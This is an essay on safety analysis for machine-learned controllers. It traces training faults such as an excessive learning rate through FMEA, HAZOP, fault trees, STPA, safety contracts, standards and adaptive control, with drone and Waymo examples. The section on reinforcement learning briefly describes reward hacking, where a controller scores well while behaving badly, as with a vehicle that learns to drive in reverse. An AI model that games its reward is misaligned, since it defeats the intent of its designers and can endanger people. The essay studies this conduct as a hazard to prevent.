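The record of the filter's interventions is a good place to start. Hobbs and colleagues require the aircraft to store the filter's inputs, outputs and periods of activity. With k = 0.05, the drone's filter has to correct every command once the deviation passes 3.2 m, whereas with k = 0.5 it would never act in calm air. A filter that intervenes constantly suggests a defect in the network, even if every flight ends safely. Without the record, a training fault could go unnoticed for years because a good filter would keep correcting the network's commands.

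The quickest repair is rollback, a return to an earlier checkpoint. It works if the fault entered training late. For example, if a run resumed after an interruption with the wrong learning rate, the checkpoint from before the interruption is sound. But if the rate was too high throughout, going back doesn't reduce the chance of getting an unstable checkpoint. In the drone example, that chance is about 9 per cent, even a few thousand steps earlier. Rollback can't correct for steering labels that lag behind the images, because every checkpoint was trained on them. Returning a fleet to last month's software also restores any defects that this month's version had fixed.

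For a lasting repair, the team corrects the training fault and retrains the network. In the drone's case, they lower the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01, which practically rules out an unstable checkpoint. The new network then needs a full set of tests, since retraining changes all the weights and may introduce a defect elsewhere. It also needs enough tests in the condition where the old network failed. If the old network left its lane on one in 40 trips into low sun, the new one has to complete 119 such trips without a failure before the team can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is lower. None of these trips may come from its training data.

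A repair that passes its tests may still not work in service. In 2025 Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses, in some cases after slowing or stopping for them. Waymo validated a software fix and released it in stages between November 5 and 17, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). When every car gets the same software, a staged release limits a new defect to part of the fleet at first. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. Most of the recorded incidents had happened after the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Incident counts can also rise because cars drive more or because more people are watching for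 violations, so the inquiry will need the number of buses the cars met as well as the number they passed.

Waymo's construction-zone fixes followed a similar course. According to the NHTSA filing, Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events until it had made operational changes to improve its cars' response to closures. Neither these changes nor the later software remedy ended the problem. California's freeway ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work, according to CBS News. Waymo may keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which restores the human backup while the company gathers the evidence.

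## Hazard analysis that includes the training process

Waymo made most of its corrections after something went wrong on the road. Hazard analysis is meant to find such problems earlier by systematically searching for a system's hazards, their causes and the measures that prevent them. Engineers developed the main methods for weapons, aircraft and chemical plants, where they usually look for broken parts, faulty software and operator mistakes. They can apply the same methods to a training run.

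The drone with one weight shows what each method adds. Its engineer has set the learning rate at 0.5 instead of 0.01. Suppose a second drone flies along a parallel line 30 m away, and the two must stay at least 20 m apart. If the second drone keeps to its line, they come closer than 20 m when the first strays more than 10 m towards it. This loss of separation is the hazard, and a collision would be the accident.

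### One fault, four methods

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can cover the steps of a process as well as the parts of a machine, so it suits training. A row for the learning rate might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Process step | Choose the training settings |
| Failure mode | The learning rate is 0.5 instead of 0.01 |
| Cause | The engineer copied the rate from an older project |
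| Local effect | The weight k keeps moving, and up to 9 per cent of checkpoints are unstable |
| System effect | With k = 0.05, a drone 1 m off its line can lose separation after 4.8 seconds |
| Present detection | The team checks that the loss does not diverge |
| Action | Lower the rate towards the end of training, and fly ten neighbouring checkpoints in simulation before release |

The "failure mode" here is the training fault, because the row describes a failure of the training process and not of the drone.

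The team then rates the severity of the effect, how often the cause occurs and how hard it is to detect, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the ratings into a risk priority number. With ratings of 9, 4 and 8, the excessive learning rate scores 288. If the simulated flights make the fault easier to detect and lower the detection rating to 3, the score falls to 108. The severity stays at 9 because a collision would be just as bad. The scores are only a rough guide to priorities, since a fault with ratings of 2, 9 and 6 also scores 108 but would do little harm.

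An FMEA usually covers one failure at a time, but 38 per cent of the benchmark faults that Jahangirova and colleagues examined combined several mistakes. Each row of an FMEA also starts from the assumption that something has failed, which is one reason Smith and colleagues proposed hazard contribution modes as a supplement.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team of specialists looks for deviations from the intended design. They divide the system into nodes, list the attributes of each node, such as flow or temperature, and combine these with guide words such as "more", "less" and "late". For each combination that makes sense, they look for causes, consequences and safeguards. Applying the guide word "more" to the attribute "learning rate" at the node "weight update" gives the fault in the FMEA row. HAZOP is useful here because the team must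 also try the other guide words.

| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| More | The rate is 0.5 | k varies widely, and some checkpoints correct too weakly |
| Less | The rate is 0.0001, and training still stops after 1,000 steps | k reaches only about 0.05 |
| As well as | Momentum of 0.9 acts on top of the planned rate | The effective rate is ten times too high |
| Late | The rate comes down only after the team has saved the checkpoint | The saved k varies as widely as with "more" |

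"Less" is the most dangerous of these, and a team that considered only excessive rates would overlook it. If k starts at 0 and the rate is 0.0001, each step moves k on average a ten-thousandth of the remaining distance to the expert's value of 0.5, so after 1,000 steps k is about 0.048. Nearly every training run then produces a drone that drifts away, compared with at most one in eleven at the excessive rate.

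To build a fault tree, engineers start from the hazard and work down through the events that could cause it. They mark whether each event needs all the causes below it or just one.

- Loss of separation (needs both)
  - The backup does not act in time
  - The drone drifts off its line (needs either)
    - The position sensor fails
    - The released network corrects too weakly (needs all three)
      - The engineer sets the learning rate at 0.5
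      - The saved checkpoint has k below 0.1
      - The tests before release miss it

Other training faults, such as a rate that is too low, would need their own branches. If the engineers can estimate the probabilities, they can multiply them along this branch. Suppose one project in 20 uses the excessive rate, 9 per cent of its checkpoints are unstable, and the tests miss half of these. Then

0.05 × 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.00225

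or about one project in 440 releases an unstable network. If the backup fails on one flight in ten, the tree gives a probability of 0.000225 for loss of separation, or one in 4,400.

That last figure is correct for a single flight but misleading for a fleet. Unlike a mechanical part, which may work today and break tomorrow, a network with a weight defect has it on every flight. If the defect shows on each flight, the backup has to work every time. It has only a 12 per cent chance of working 20 times in a row, even if its failures are independent. After a few dozen flights, the probability of at least one loss of separation is therefore close to one in 440, almost the same as it would be without a backup.

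Analysts who use STPA treat safety as a problem of control. A controller acts on a process and receives feedback from it, and the controller may be a computer, a person or an organisation. The development team is therefore a controller too. One of its control actions is "release checkpoint", and the process it controls is the fleet. The analysts consider four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

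| Unsafe form | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The team has a sound network but does not release it, so the fleet keeps flying with k = 0.05 |
| Given | The team releases a checkpoint with k = 0.05 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The team releases a checkpoint before its simulated flights are complete |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The team continues a staged release although the safety filters on the first drones are correcting every command |

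The next step is to explain why a competent team might do any of this. A team that sees only the loss can't tell k = 0.05 from k = 0.95, and it may also have a delivery date to meet. The remedies are better feedback, such as results from simulated flights and records from the filters, and a rule that nobody releases a checkpoint without this feedback. STPA is good for finding organisational causes like these, but it does not provide a limit for the learning rate.

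*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to the development of three AI systems, including a reinforcement learning controller for insulin injections. It concludes that STPA's main concepts and steps apply to AI systems but need adapting to features such as opaque models. For the insulin controller, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months, which is longer than most teams could spend on each new version of a network.

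### Methods made for machine learning

Several researchers have adapted these methods to show analysts where training fits in. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called HILLS, which divides a system into three levels: the whole machine, the life cycle of its machine-learning component, and the inside of the network. The paper calls problems at the two lower levels "latent hazards" because a wrong label or setting cannot cause a mishap directly. Most of these are training faults or weight defects rather than hazards in Leveson and Thomas's sense.

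The example is an underwater robot that uses a camera to find its dock. One hazard for the whole robot is an erratic trajectory. The life-cycle analysis includes hyperparameters, which are the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate. For the node "hyperparameter setting", it lists the deviation "wrong setting" and recommends checking and monitoring the settings. At the network level, one row traces faulty feature extraction to dying ReLUs, and those to a learning rate that is too large.

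The remedy in that row is to choose a suitable learning rate, but it doesn't specify anything an engineer could measure. Dying ReLUs are only one possible consequence of an excessive rate. The guide words are less precise than in an ordinary HAZOP, because "wrong" does not distinguish a high rate from a low one. HILLS keeps the guide word "more" but redefines it to mean a large amount of data.

Connecting the levels is harder than filling in the rows. Qi and colleagues propose looking for matching guide words. For example, "no localisation" at one level suggests a link to "no action" at another. They acknowledge that this works only if experts happen to choose identical words. Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram that assigns probabilities to causes and effects, but their probabilities are illustrative and they describe its practical use as an open challenge. The published examples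 do not follow an excessive learning rate all the way to an erratic trajectory.

Most STPA studies of systems with machine learning had left out training when Qi, Dong and colleagues reviewed them in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). They narrowed 144 search results to 31 studies and classified only two as modelling the development process as well as operation. All 31 treated the network as a single component, without examining its layers.

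Qi and colleagues introduced DeepSTPA to fill these gaps. It adds control loops for each stage of development and for the layers of the network. Their example is an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning. The unsafe control actions they identify include an incomplete reward function and a "wrong hyperparameter setting", both by developers. An analyst can also include developers in an ordinary STPA, as Rismani and colleagues did, although Qi and colleagues say the original STPA cannot identify such actions without a model of the development process. Hobbs and colleagues also listed unsuitable training among the causes of unsafe commands in their analysis of a formation flight.

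The DeepSTPA study analyses the causes and remedies of one unsafe action, a gap between the network's estimate of an action's value and the true maximum. It lists poor generalisation as a possible cause and more varied training data as a remedy. It includes no such analysis for a wrong training setting, so an engineer can't learn from it which settings matter most or how the car would behave. The same researchers rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than STPA at finding hazards and causes, but also as more time-consuming and harder to use. They give verbal ratings such as "low" and "high", without measured hours or counts of missed hazards.

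*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025), from the self-driving truck company Torc, offers a more practical starting point. It divides machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment, and lists likely failures and remedies for each. One failure in the training step is "poor parameter configuration", and the remedy is to monitor loss and accuracy in real time. The next step, tuning, includes unsuitable hyperparameters, and the remedy is to search systematically for better ones.

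An excessive learning rate fits under either step, but neither remedy is sure to detect it. The loss can level off normally, and a search that relies on offline steering error may select a network that drives badly.

The template comes with entries for the pipeline step, the failure mode, its possible causes and current best practice. A team still has to judge the effect on its own vehicle and rate the severity, which is the difficult part. The template can help a team avoid forgetting a step, and after a failure in service it gives the team a list of training choices to investigate. Schmitt and colleagues leave demonstrating its benefits with a worked example to future work, so its value in finding real faults is unproven.

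Language models can reduce the effort such analyses take. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help with an STPA of an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took the model a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. With human supervision, the model merged the hazards into 50, and the researchers chose three of these for further analysis.

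One unsafe control action identified in the study was upgrading the model without analysing it thoroughly. Data scientists could do this because they trust a new version's improvements too much. A drone team that releases a checkpoint too early makes a similar mistake, so the approach can find mistakes in development as well as operation. But the app is not a safety-critical machine, and the study did not measure how many important hazards the model missed.

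Long lists also take time to review. At five minutes per hazard, an engineer would need about 97 hours to review all 1,159. Some entries are not hazards as Leveson and Thomas define them. For example, the lack of a central monitoring dashboard, one of the final 50, is better classed as a cause. Current language models would probably produce a better list than GPT-4o, but someone who knows the machine would still have to decide which entries matter. Hong and colleagues likewise leave judgements of relevance and importance to developers.

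Burton's causal model helps organise these analyses because it separates what engineers can do during development from what the system can do in operation. For the drone, a lower learning rate addresses the cause of the weight defect, and simulated flights measure how serious the defect is. In operation, the safety filter keeps wrong commands from becoming a hazard. Burton also suggests listing whatever could weaken each measure, such as a shortage of training data for rare conditions. Analysts can follow the causal chain forwards from a type of defect or backwards from a failure found in testing.

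### Why engineers struggle to trace a fault forwards

The FMEA row was easy to complete because the drone's network has one weight and its equation of motion is known. An industrial working group with members from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales tried something similar for real neural networks. Its analysis covered supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. The group went through a typical development process and looked for choices that could introduce a fault (Delseny et al., 2021 white paper). It wanted to find how each fault would affect the system, then define ways to prevent, detect or mitigate the fault.

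One of their examples is setting all the starting weights to zero. In a standard network, this makes the units in a layer behave identically, so they cannot learn different features. Even with such examples, the group found that working out how a training fault affects system safety was "intractable in practice", which they blamed on the opacity and complexity of the training phase.

This objection is serious for any FMEA of training because it concerns the system-effect column. An excessive learning rate leaves a weight defect that varies with the random seed and the checkpoint, and the defect's consequences depend on the machine and its surroundings.

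Engineers can trace some faults by experiment instead of analysis, as Block and colleagues did with simulated robots. But the same fault harmed some of those robots and not others, so engineers would have to repeat the experiment for each machine.

The number of experiments also grows quickly. Suppose training involves 20 settings and each can be wrong in three ways. Testing each mistake on its own with ten random seeds means training 600 networks. Testing every pair of mistakes means training another 17,100, and each network then needs closed-loop tests. This might be feasible for a small controller that trains in a minute, but not for a large network that processes camera images.

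The working group chose eight properties that lie between training choices and safety: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. An engineer can more easily judge how a training choice affects robustness than how it affects the chance of a collision. But the group considered these properties necessary for safety, not sufficient. A network can be robust, in the sense of giving similar outputs for similar inputs, and still be consistently wrong, as when a car follows a removed lane marking in every kind of light.

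### Working back from the hazard

Another way round the objection is to begin with the hazard and derive a measurable limit on the network's behaviour. The limit must hold whatever happened in training. Burton expresses such a limit as a safety contract:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A(i) stands for the assumptions about the input i and its surroundings, M(i) is the output for that input, and G is the guarantee that the output must satisfy whenever the assumptions hold.

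For the drone, suppose that gusts can move it by up to 0.3 m per step and that no command can exceed 0.5. Under those conditions the recoverable set extends 2 m from the line. The contract therefore assumes that the drone is at a deviation x of no more than 2 m, and guarantees that the command u keeps it there:

|1.1x + u| + 0.3 ≤ 2

The hardest case is at the edge, where x = 2.

| k | Command at 2 m | Largest possible next deviation | Result |
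|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.10 | 2.40 m | Fails |
| 0.15 | −0.30 | 2.20 m | Fails |
| 0.25 | −0.50 | 2.00 m | Passes |
| 0.50 | −0.50 (motor limit) | 2.00 m | Passes |
| 0.95 | −0.50 (motor limit) | 2.00 m | Passes |

This limit separates k = 0.05 from k = 0.95, which the loss could not do. It also rejects k = 0.15, which is safe in calm air but not in these gusts. If k is normally distributed, about 20 per cent of checkpoints trained at the excessive rate fail the test, compared with almost none of those trained at 0.01. The test also rejects the network whose learning rate was too low. The team does not have to predict the effect of either mistake, because the team tests the behaviour that matters for the hazard.

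The approach has also worked for a small aircraft controller. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and researchers built neural networks to replace its large lookup tables. They used a program called Reluplex to prove properties such as the absence of unnecessary turning advice. A proof about the finished weights holds regardless of how they were trained, and Delseny and colleagues suggest that such proofs may justify relaxing some of the requirements on training.

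Reluplex can prove only properties that engineers can write as linear combinations of variables, and the networks it has handled are of moderate size, such as eight layers of 300 units. For a camera network, even stating the guarantee is difficult. Burton explains that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague. Engineers have to specify what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden from view the pedestrian can be, and how many consecutive misses the car can tolerate. The tolerable number of misses depends on the available braking distance, since a car travelling at 20 m/s with ten images a second covers 20 m during ten consecutive misses.

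Since engineers cannot test every image, they usually have to accept a small probability of violating the contract. ISO 21448, the safety standard for the car's intended functions, requires a numerical acceptance criterion for this probability and validation targets that the team can check on a sample. If the criterion is at most one violation in 10,000 inputs, the team must test about 30,000 independent inputs without a violation to be 95 per cent confident of meeting it.

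Even that result applies only to the mix of inputs in the sample, and Burton notes that engineers never know the true mix exactly for a complex system such as a self-driving car.

Working back from hazards also does not address hazards that nobody listed. And although a contract protects against mistakes in training, the contract itself can be wrong. For example, if the contract for lane keeping requires an accurate distance to the nearest visible line, a car that follows a removed but still visible marking will satisfy it.

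Teams need to check the training process because doing so can reveal a training fault even when the tests contain no input that exposes the resulting defect in the weights. They should record the learning rate and its schedule, make sure that interrupted runs resume correctly, and compare the controller with others trained at a lower rate and from different seeds. A failed check is a reason to investigate before release, although it does not show that the network is dangerous.

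This combination avoids the traceability objection without refuting it. In the FMEA, the engineer can enter the limit that the fault might break, here the 2 m contract, and the test that would detect the violation, without having to predict the accident that a learning rate of 0.5 would cause. For a small controller with a known equation of motion, the team can rely mostly on the limit. For a large camera network, where the guarantee is incomplete and the tests cover few of the possible inputs, the team has to rely more on checks of the process.

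### What standards require of training

Road-vehicle standards already extend safety analysis to training, though in general terms. Schmitt and colleagues point to an annex of ISO 21448 that describes an analysis of the off-line training process. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for analyses to make sure engineers apply rigorous methods and best practices throughout machine-learning development.

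UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that reached its third edition in 2023, requires developers to make a safety case. As the National Academies describe it, they must support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning. The requirements include acceptable data for training and testing, best practice in verification, and reasonable robustness to variation in the data. The drone's team could support a claim that its training was sound with the comparison of learning rates, the results from neighbouring checkpoints and the test of the 2 m contract.

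Schmitt and colleagues conclude that these standards mention the need for systematic analysis but do not prescribe specific techniques. They have an interest in this conclusion because they offer their own technique. Still, no fixed limit on the learning rate would suit every network, so a standard that required evidence that the team had compared several rates would be more useful than one that set a limit.

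For functional safety more generally, the main document is still ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It mentions FMEA "at the process level", which could include training, but Schmitt and colleagues found little guidance on how to do it. TR 5469 is also a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

ISO/IEC are preparing a successor, the TS 22440 series, titled *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It keeps the scope of the original report, including the details on machine learning. Its first part is titled "Requirements", so some of the present advice may become stricter. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026.

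European aviation guidance treats training as a stage of development that needs its own verification. Aircraft engineers traditionally follow a V-shaped process, in which each level of design on the way down has a matching level of testing on the way up. *CoDANN II* (2021), a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, presents a W-shaped version. Engineers plan how the network will learn, train it and verify the learning process. They then build the model into the aircraft's software and verify it again. Engineers would choose the learning rate during planning and could review that choice when they verify the learning process.

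In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) justifies this approach by arguing that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. That supports checking the training process even where engineers test the finished network thoroughly. The agency also wants the amount of evidence to match the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. A network that only suggests a route to a pilot would therefore need less evidence about its training than one that flies the aircraft.

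The binding rules are not ready. On November 10, 2025, EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers AI systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

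EASA is also extending its guidance, which had not covered controllers like the one in the planned formation flight. A draft concept paper released in June 2026 adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate without a person present (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by August 12.

Industry is writing a more detailed aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324, also known as ARP6983. It covers how developers should build such systems and show that they are fit for certification. A draft went out for consultation in August 2025, according to *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), a notice from EUROCAE, the European body that helps to write the standard. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026.

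## Does hazard analysis need to go beyond reinforcement learning?

Two recent methods for analysing the safety of trained controllers, RL-STPA and AMLAS-RL, cover only reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has hazards of its own, but an excessive learning rate can do the same damage to a network trained without rewards.

### The case for a separate analysis

The designer of a reinforcement learning controller has to express everything the machine should do as a reward. If the reward leaves something out, the controller may score well while behaving badly, which researchers call reward hacking. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) gives the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse. A reward for reaching the goal would not discourage this, but driving in reverse could be dangerous depending on how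 the vehicle carries its load.

The controller also has to try actions before it has learned what they do, which can be dangerous on a real machine. Training in a simulator avoids this, but differences between the simulator and the real world can then create hazards.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adds that reinforcement learning controllers are hard to examine part by part. Conventional flight software has separate parts for perception, path planning and motor control, which engineers can examine individually, but a reinforcement learning network often goes straight from sensor readings to commands. STPA normally starts from individual control actions. For such a network, the analyst would have to consider every combination of state and action at once, which is impossible in practice.

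In their method, analysts define losses and hazards as usual, then divide the mission, rather than the network, into phases such as take-off, obstacle avoidance and landing. They train the network on the whole mission but test it on each phase separately. For each phase, they list the ways in which the network's actions could be unsafe, such as avoiding an obstacle too late or too weakly. To find the causes, they add sensor noise, delays, wind or fog to the simulation and see when the network fails. They use the results to limit where the machine may operate, or to change the reward and the training conditions, and then repeat the cycle.

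To demonstrate the method, Senczyszyn and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone for 20 million steps with PPO. It had to fly through a forest, stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles and deliver its parcel within 0.5 m of the target. In the baseline test of obstacle avoidance, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 episodes in still air, and every time in a breeze of 2.25 m/s. Its success rate fell to 95 per cent at 4.5 m/s, 55 per cent at 9 m/s and 40 per cent at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees in still air, the rate was 90 per cent.

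In still air the drone had a success rate of 100 per cent, but it sometimes came closer than 0.25 m to the tree, which the analysis lists as a hazard. Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions that closely match its training, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s. If the 95 per cent success rate at that wind speed means 19 flights out of 20, the true failure rate could be as high as 22 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

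They trace the failures to a lack of wind in training and to a reward that did not enforce the minimum distance. To fix these problems, they added training stages with increasing wind and added a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a slide presentation of the same work, that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55 to 95 per cent. The new stages also gave the drone 3 million more training steps at each wind level, so longer training may explain part of the improvement.

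The learning rate, 0.0003, appears in a table of settings that an automatic search chose in 50 trials. The hazard analysis does not discuss it, so a team that followed the example could apply the wrong remedy. Suppose tests show that the one-weight drone sometimes drifts off its line, and the team adds windier flights to its training without lowering the learning rate of 0.5. If the wind raises the variance of the deviations from 1 to 1.2, the standard deviation of k grows from 0.30 to 0.47. Assuming a normal distribution, the share of unstable checkpoints would rise from 9 to about 20 per cent. The team would have to lower the learning rate before the drone could benefit from the windier flights.

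Imrie and colleagues propose AMLAS-RL, a method that covers all of development. It adapts AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), an existing procedure for building a safety case for a network trained by supervised learning. Because a reinforcement learning controller generates its own data, AMLAS-RL replaces the datasets with a training plan, a test plan for the developers and a verification plan that an independent team withholds from the developers. The developers also log the reward function and their other design choices. When the finished system fails, engineers record the sequence of states that led to the failure, because a single wrong output may not explain it.

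Imrie and colleagues try the procedure on a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out.

| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Independent random tests | Independent tests near an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

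The vehicle passed 1,000 tests by the developers and 500 random ones by the independent team. It missed two requirements in 250 tests that began close to the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise revising the plans. The targeted tests were worth running, but some of the margins are too narrow to be conclusive. A vehicle that reaches the goal on exactly 60 per cent of such trips would score 57.6 per cent or less about one time in four, and one with a true rate of 59 per cent would pass the developers' test about as often. The limit on unsafe zones also seems to apply to every trip, and an average of 15.9 steps could include individual trips of 40.

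Much of the procedure is not specific to reinforcement learning. Imrie and colleagues leave the first of AMLAS's six stages unchanged and alter the verification stage only slightly. They also keep AMLAS's data standards of relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, and apply them to the simulator.

### The same fault without a reward

Suppose the one-weight drone uses its network only for perception. The network estimates the drone's deviation from a camera image, and a conventional controller turns the estimate into a command. The estimate is cx, where the weight c should be 1, and the controller commands half of it in the opposite direction, so

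next x = (1.1 − 0.5c)x

The drone drifts away if c is below 0.2. If the team trains the network at the same excessive learning rate as before, on labels with errors of 0.3 m, c has a standard deviation of 0.30. The limit of 0.2 is now 2.7 standard deviations below the correct value, so about 0.4 per cent of checkpoints are unstable.

A gentler controller might command only a fifth of the estimated deviation. The drone then drifts away if c is below 0.5, and nearly 5 per cent of the checkpoints are unstable. The training fault and the network are the same in both cases. The advantage of the separate controller is that its equation gives engineers a limit for c before training begins.

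An imitation-trained controller has no reward either. The original one-weight drone and Block and colleagues' simulated robots both learned by imitation, so a method limited to reinforcement learning would not cover them. RL-STPA's tests by mission phase could still work well for such controllers, because a network that learned from human drivers to turn images into steering angles is just as hard to divide into parts as one trained by reinforcement learning.

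Other robot controllers start as large models already trained on text, images or recordings from many robots. Engineers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples from their own robot. Too high a learning rate at this stage can erase abilities the model already had. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose a pretrained controller has k = 0.5, which suits outdoor flight. A team fine-tunes it for a sheltered hall. There, the deviation shrinks by 10 per cent per step without correction, and the expert uses k = 0.05. The training data have the same variance and noise as before. The table shows the average result after 100 training steps.

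| Learning rate | k | Squared error indoors | Factor per step indoors | Factor per step outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

The highest learning rate gives the lowest error on the new data, and the drone flies stably indoors, but outdoors its deviation grows by 5 per cent per step. A team that tests only indoors would choose the checkpoint trained at this rate. The lower rates would also bring k down to 0.05 if training continued long enough, so the result here depends on how far the weights move in total.

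A model with a single weight exaggerates the conflict between the two tasks. In a large model, the tasks depend partly on different weights, so the model can do both and may lose only part of an earlier ability. It is hard to predict which part. Engineers can reduce this loss of ability by mixing old examples into the new data, and detect it by repeating the old tests. Hazard analysts who treat fine-tuning as a small change to an approved controller could leave those tests out.

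### Controllers that keep learning

Some controllers keep changing their weights during operation, for example to compensate for damage to a wing. Aircraft engineers call this adaptive control. Nguyen, Krishnakumar and Boskovic use "adaptive gain" and "learning rate" for the same quantity in *An Optimal Control Modification to Model-Reference Adaptive Control for Fast Adaptation*. In such a controller, the learning rate is part of the control loop, and an excessive rate can cause a failure within seconds.

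For a simple example, suppose a steady wind begins to push a drone sideways at 1 m/s. The drone commands a sideways speed of −x − w, where x is its deviation in metres and w is its estimate of the wind. It learns by changing w at a rate of γx per second, so γ is the learning rate. If commands took effect immediately, the drone would return to its line for any positive γ. In practice the sensors, computer and motors all cause delay. The longest delay at which the drone remains stable is

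arctan(ω/γ) / ω, where ω² = (1 + √(1 + 4γ²)) / 2

Here ω is the frequency, in radians per second, at which a disturbance comes back around the loop at its original size. The table compares this delay with the largest deviation the wind causes when there is no delay.

| Learning rate γ | Largest deviation | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m (permanent) | 1.57 s |
| 1 | 0.55 m | 0.71 s |
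| 10 | 0.25 m | 0.097 s |
| 100 | 0.09 m | 0.010 s |

Faster learning keeps the drone closer to its line but makes it less tolerant of delay. Raising γ from 10 to 100 cuts the deviation by less than two thirds and the tolerable delay by about nine tenths. Even at γ = 10, a delay of 0.1 seconds is too long, because the drone keeps changing its wind estimate in response to a deviation it has since corrected, and each swing is larger than the last.

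The limit also depends on the inputs. In a neural network, an input multiplies its weight when the output is computed and multiplies the gradient when that weight is updated, so doubling the input has the same effect as quadrupling γ. With γ = 10, doubling the input would reduce the tolerable delay from 0.097 to 0.025 seconds. If an aircraft's inputs grow with its speed, a learning rate that passed every test at low speed could make the aircraft unstable at high speed.

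Engineers most want fast learning after a serious failure, since a damaged aircraft may not stay in the air long enough for slow learning. But Nguyen and colleagues explain that fast learning causes rapid oscillations, which can set off motions that the designers' model leaves out. For the same reason, Yucelen and Haddad's *Low-Frequency Learning and Fast Adaptation in Model Reference Adaptive Control* describes the need for high learning rates as a possibly serious limitation of adaptive controllers.

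To remedy this, Nguyen and colleagues add a damping term to the learning rule. In a simplified version for the drone, w changes at a rate of γ(x − w) instead of γx. With γ = 100, the tolerable delay rises from 0.01 to 0.78 seconds, but the drone stays 0.5 m off its line for as long as the wind blows. Weaker damping would bring the drone closer to its line but make it less tolerant of delay. Tech Briefs reports that NASA successfully tested a controller with this kind of damping on an F/A-18A research aircraft.

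Certifying such a controller is difficult. Engineers normally have to demonstrate a stability margin, such as the extra delay a controller can tolerate. Nguyen pointed out in *Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain* that there was no standard tool for calculating these margins in nonlinear adaptive control, and called this a barrier to its use in safety-critical systems.

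Learning can also go wrong when the controller is performing well. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, describes a controller that learns how its commands affect the aircraft. When it flies well, its commands hardly change and most of the variation in its measurements is noise, so it may wrongly learn that its commands have almost no effect. One remedy is to add small, deliberate changes to the commands so that the controller can learn from their effects. This is a mild form of exploration, so even the hazard of exploration is not limited to reinforcement learning.

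*Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, a master's thesis (Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia, 2026), provides more recent evidence from a simulated Cessna Citation jet. Some of the controllers it tests start with a policy trained in advance by reinforcement learning and continue to learn in flight. They have one learning rate for the actor, the network that chooses commands, and another for the critic, which guides the actor's learning. In 30-second simulated flights, one of these controllers failed far more often when the actor's rate exceeded 0.05 or the critic's exceeded 0.1. Rates that were too low left the aircraft unable to adapt to faults in time. Pitch control was best with an actor rate below 0.05, but sideways control needed a rate below 0.01, so a rate chosen from pitch tests alone could be too high for sideways control.

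Once the learning rates were in the stable range, several other learning settings made almost no difference, but the reward weights mattered. Putting more weight on sideslip improved one controller's tracking in normal flight but tended to worsen it when the rudder was stuck. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia eventually chose reward weights that gave an average tracking error of 26 per cent, although the policy without in-flight learning averaged only 9 per cent. The averages left out the scenarios in which a controller failed, so they did not reflect that the chosen version could keep control with an inverted elevator and the other could not.

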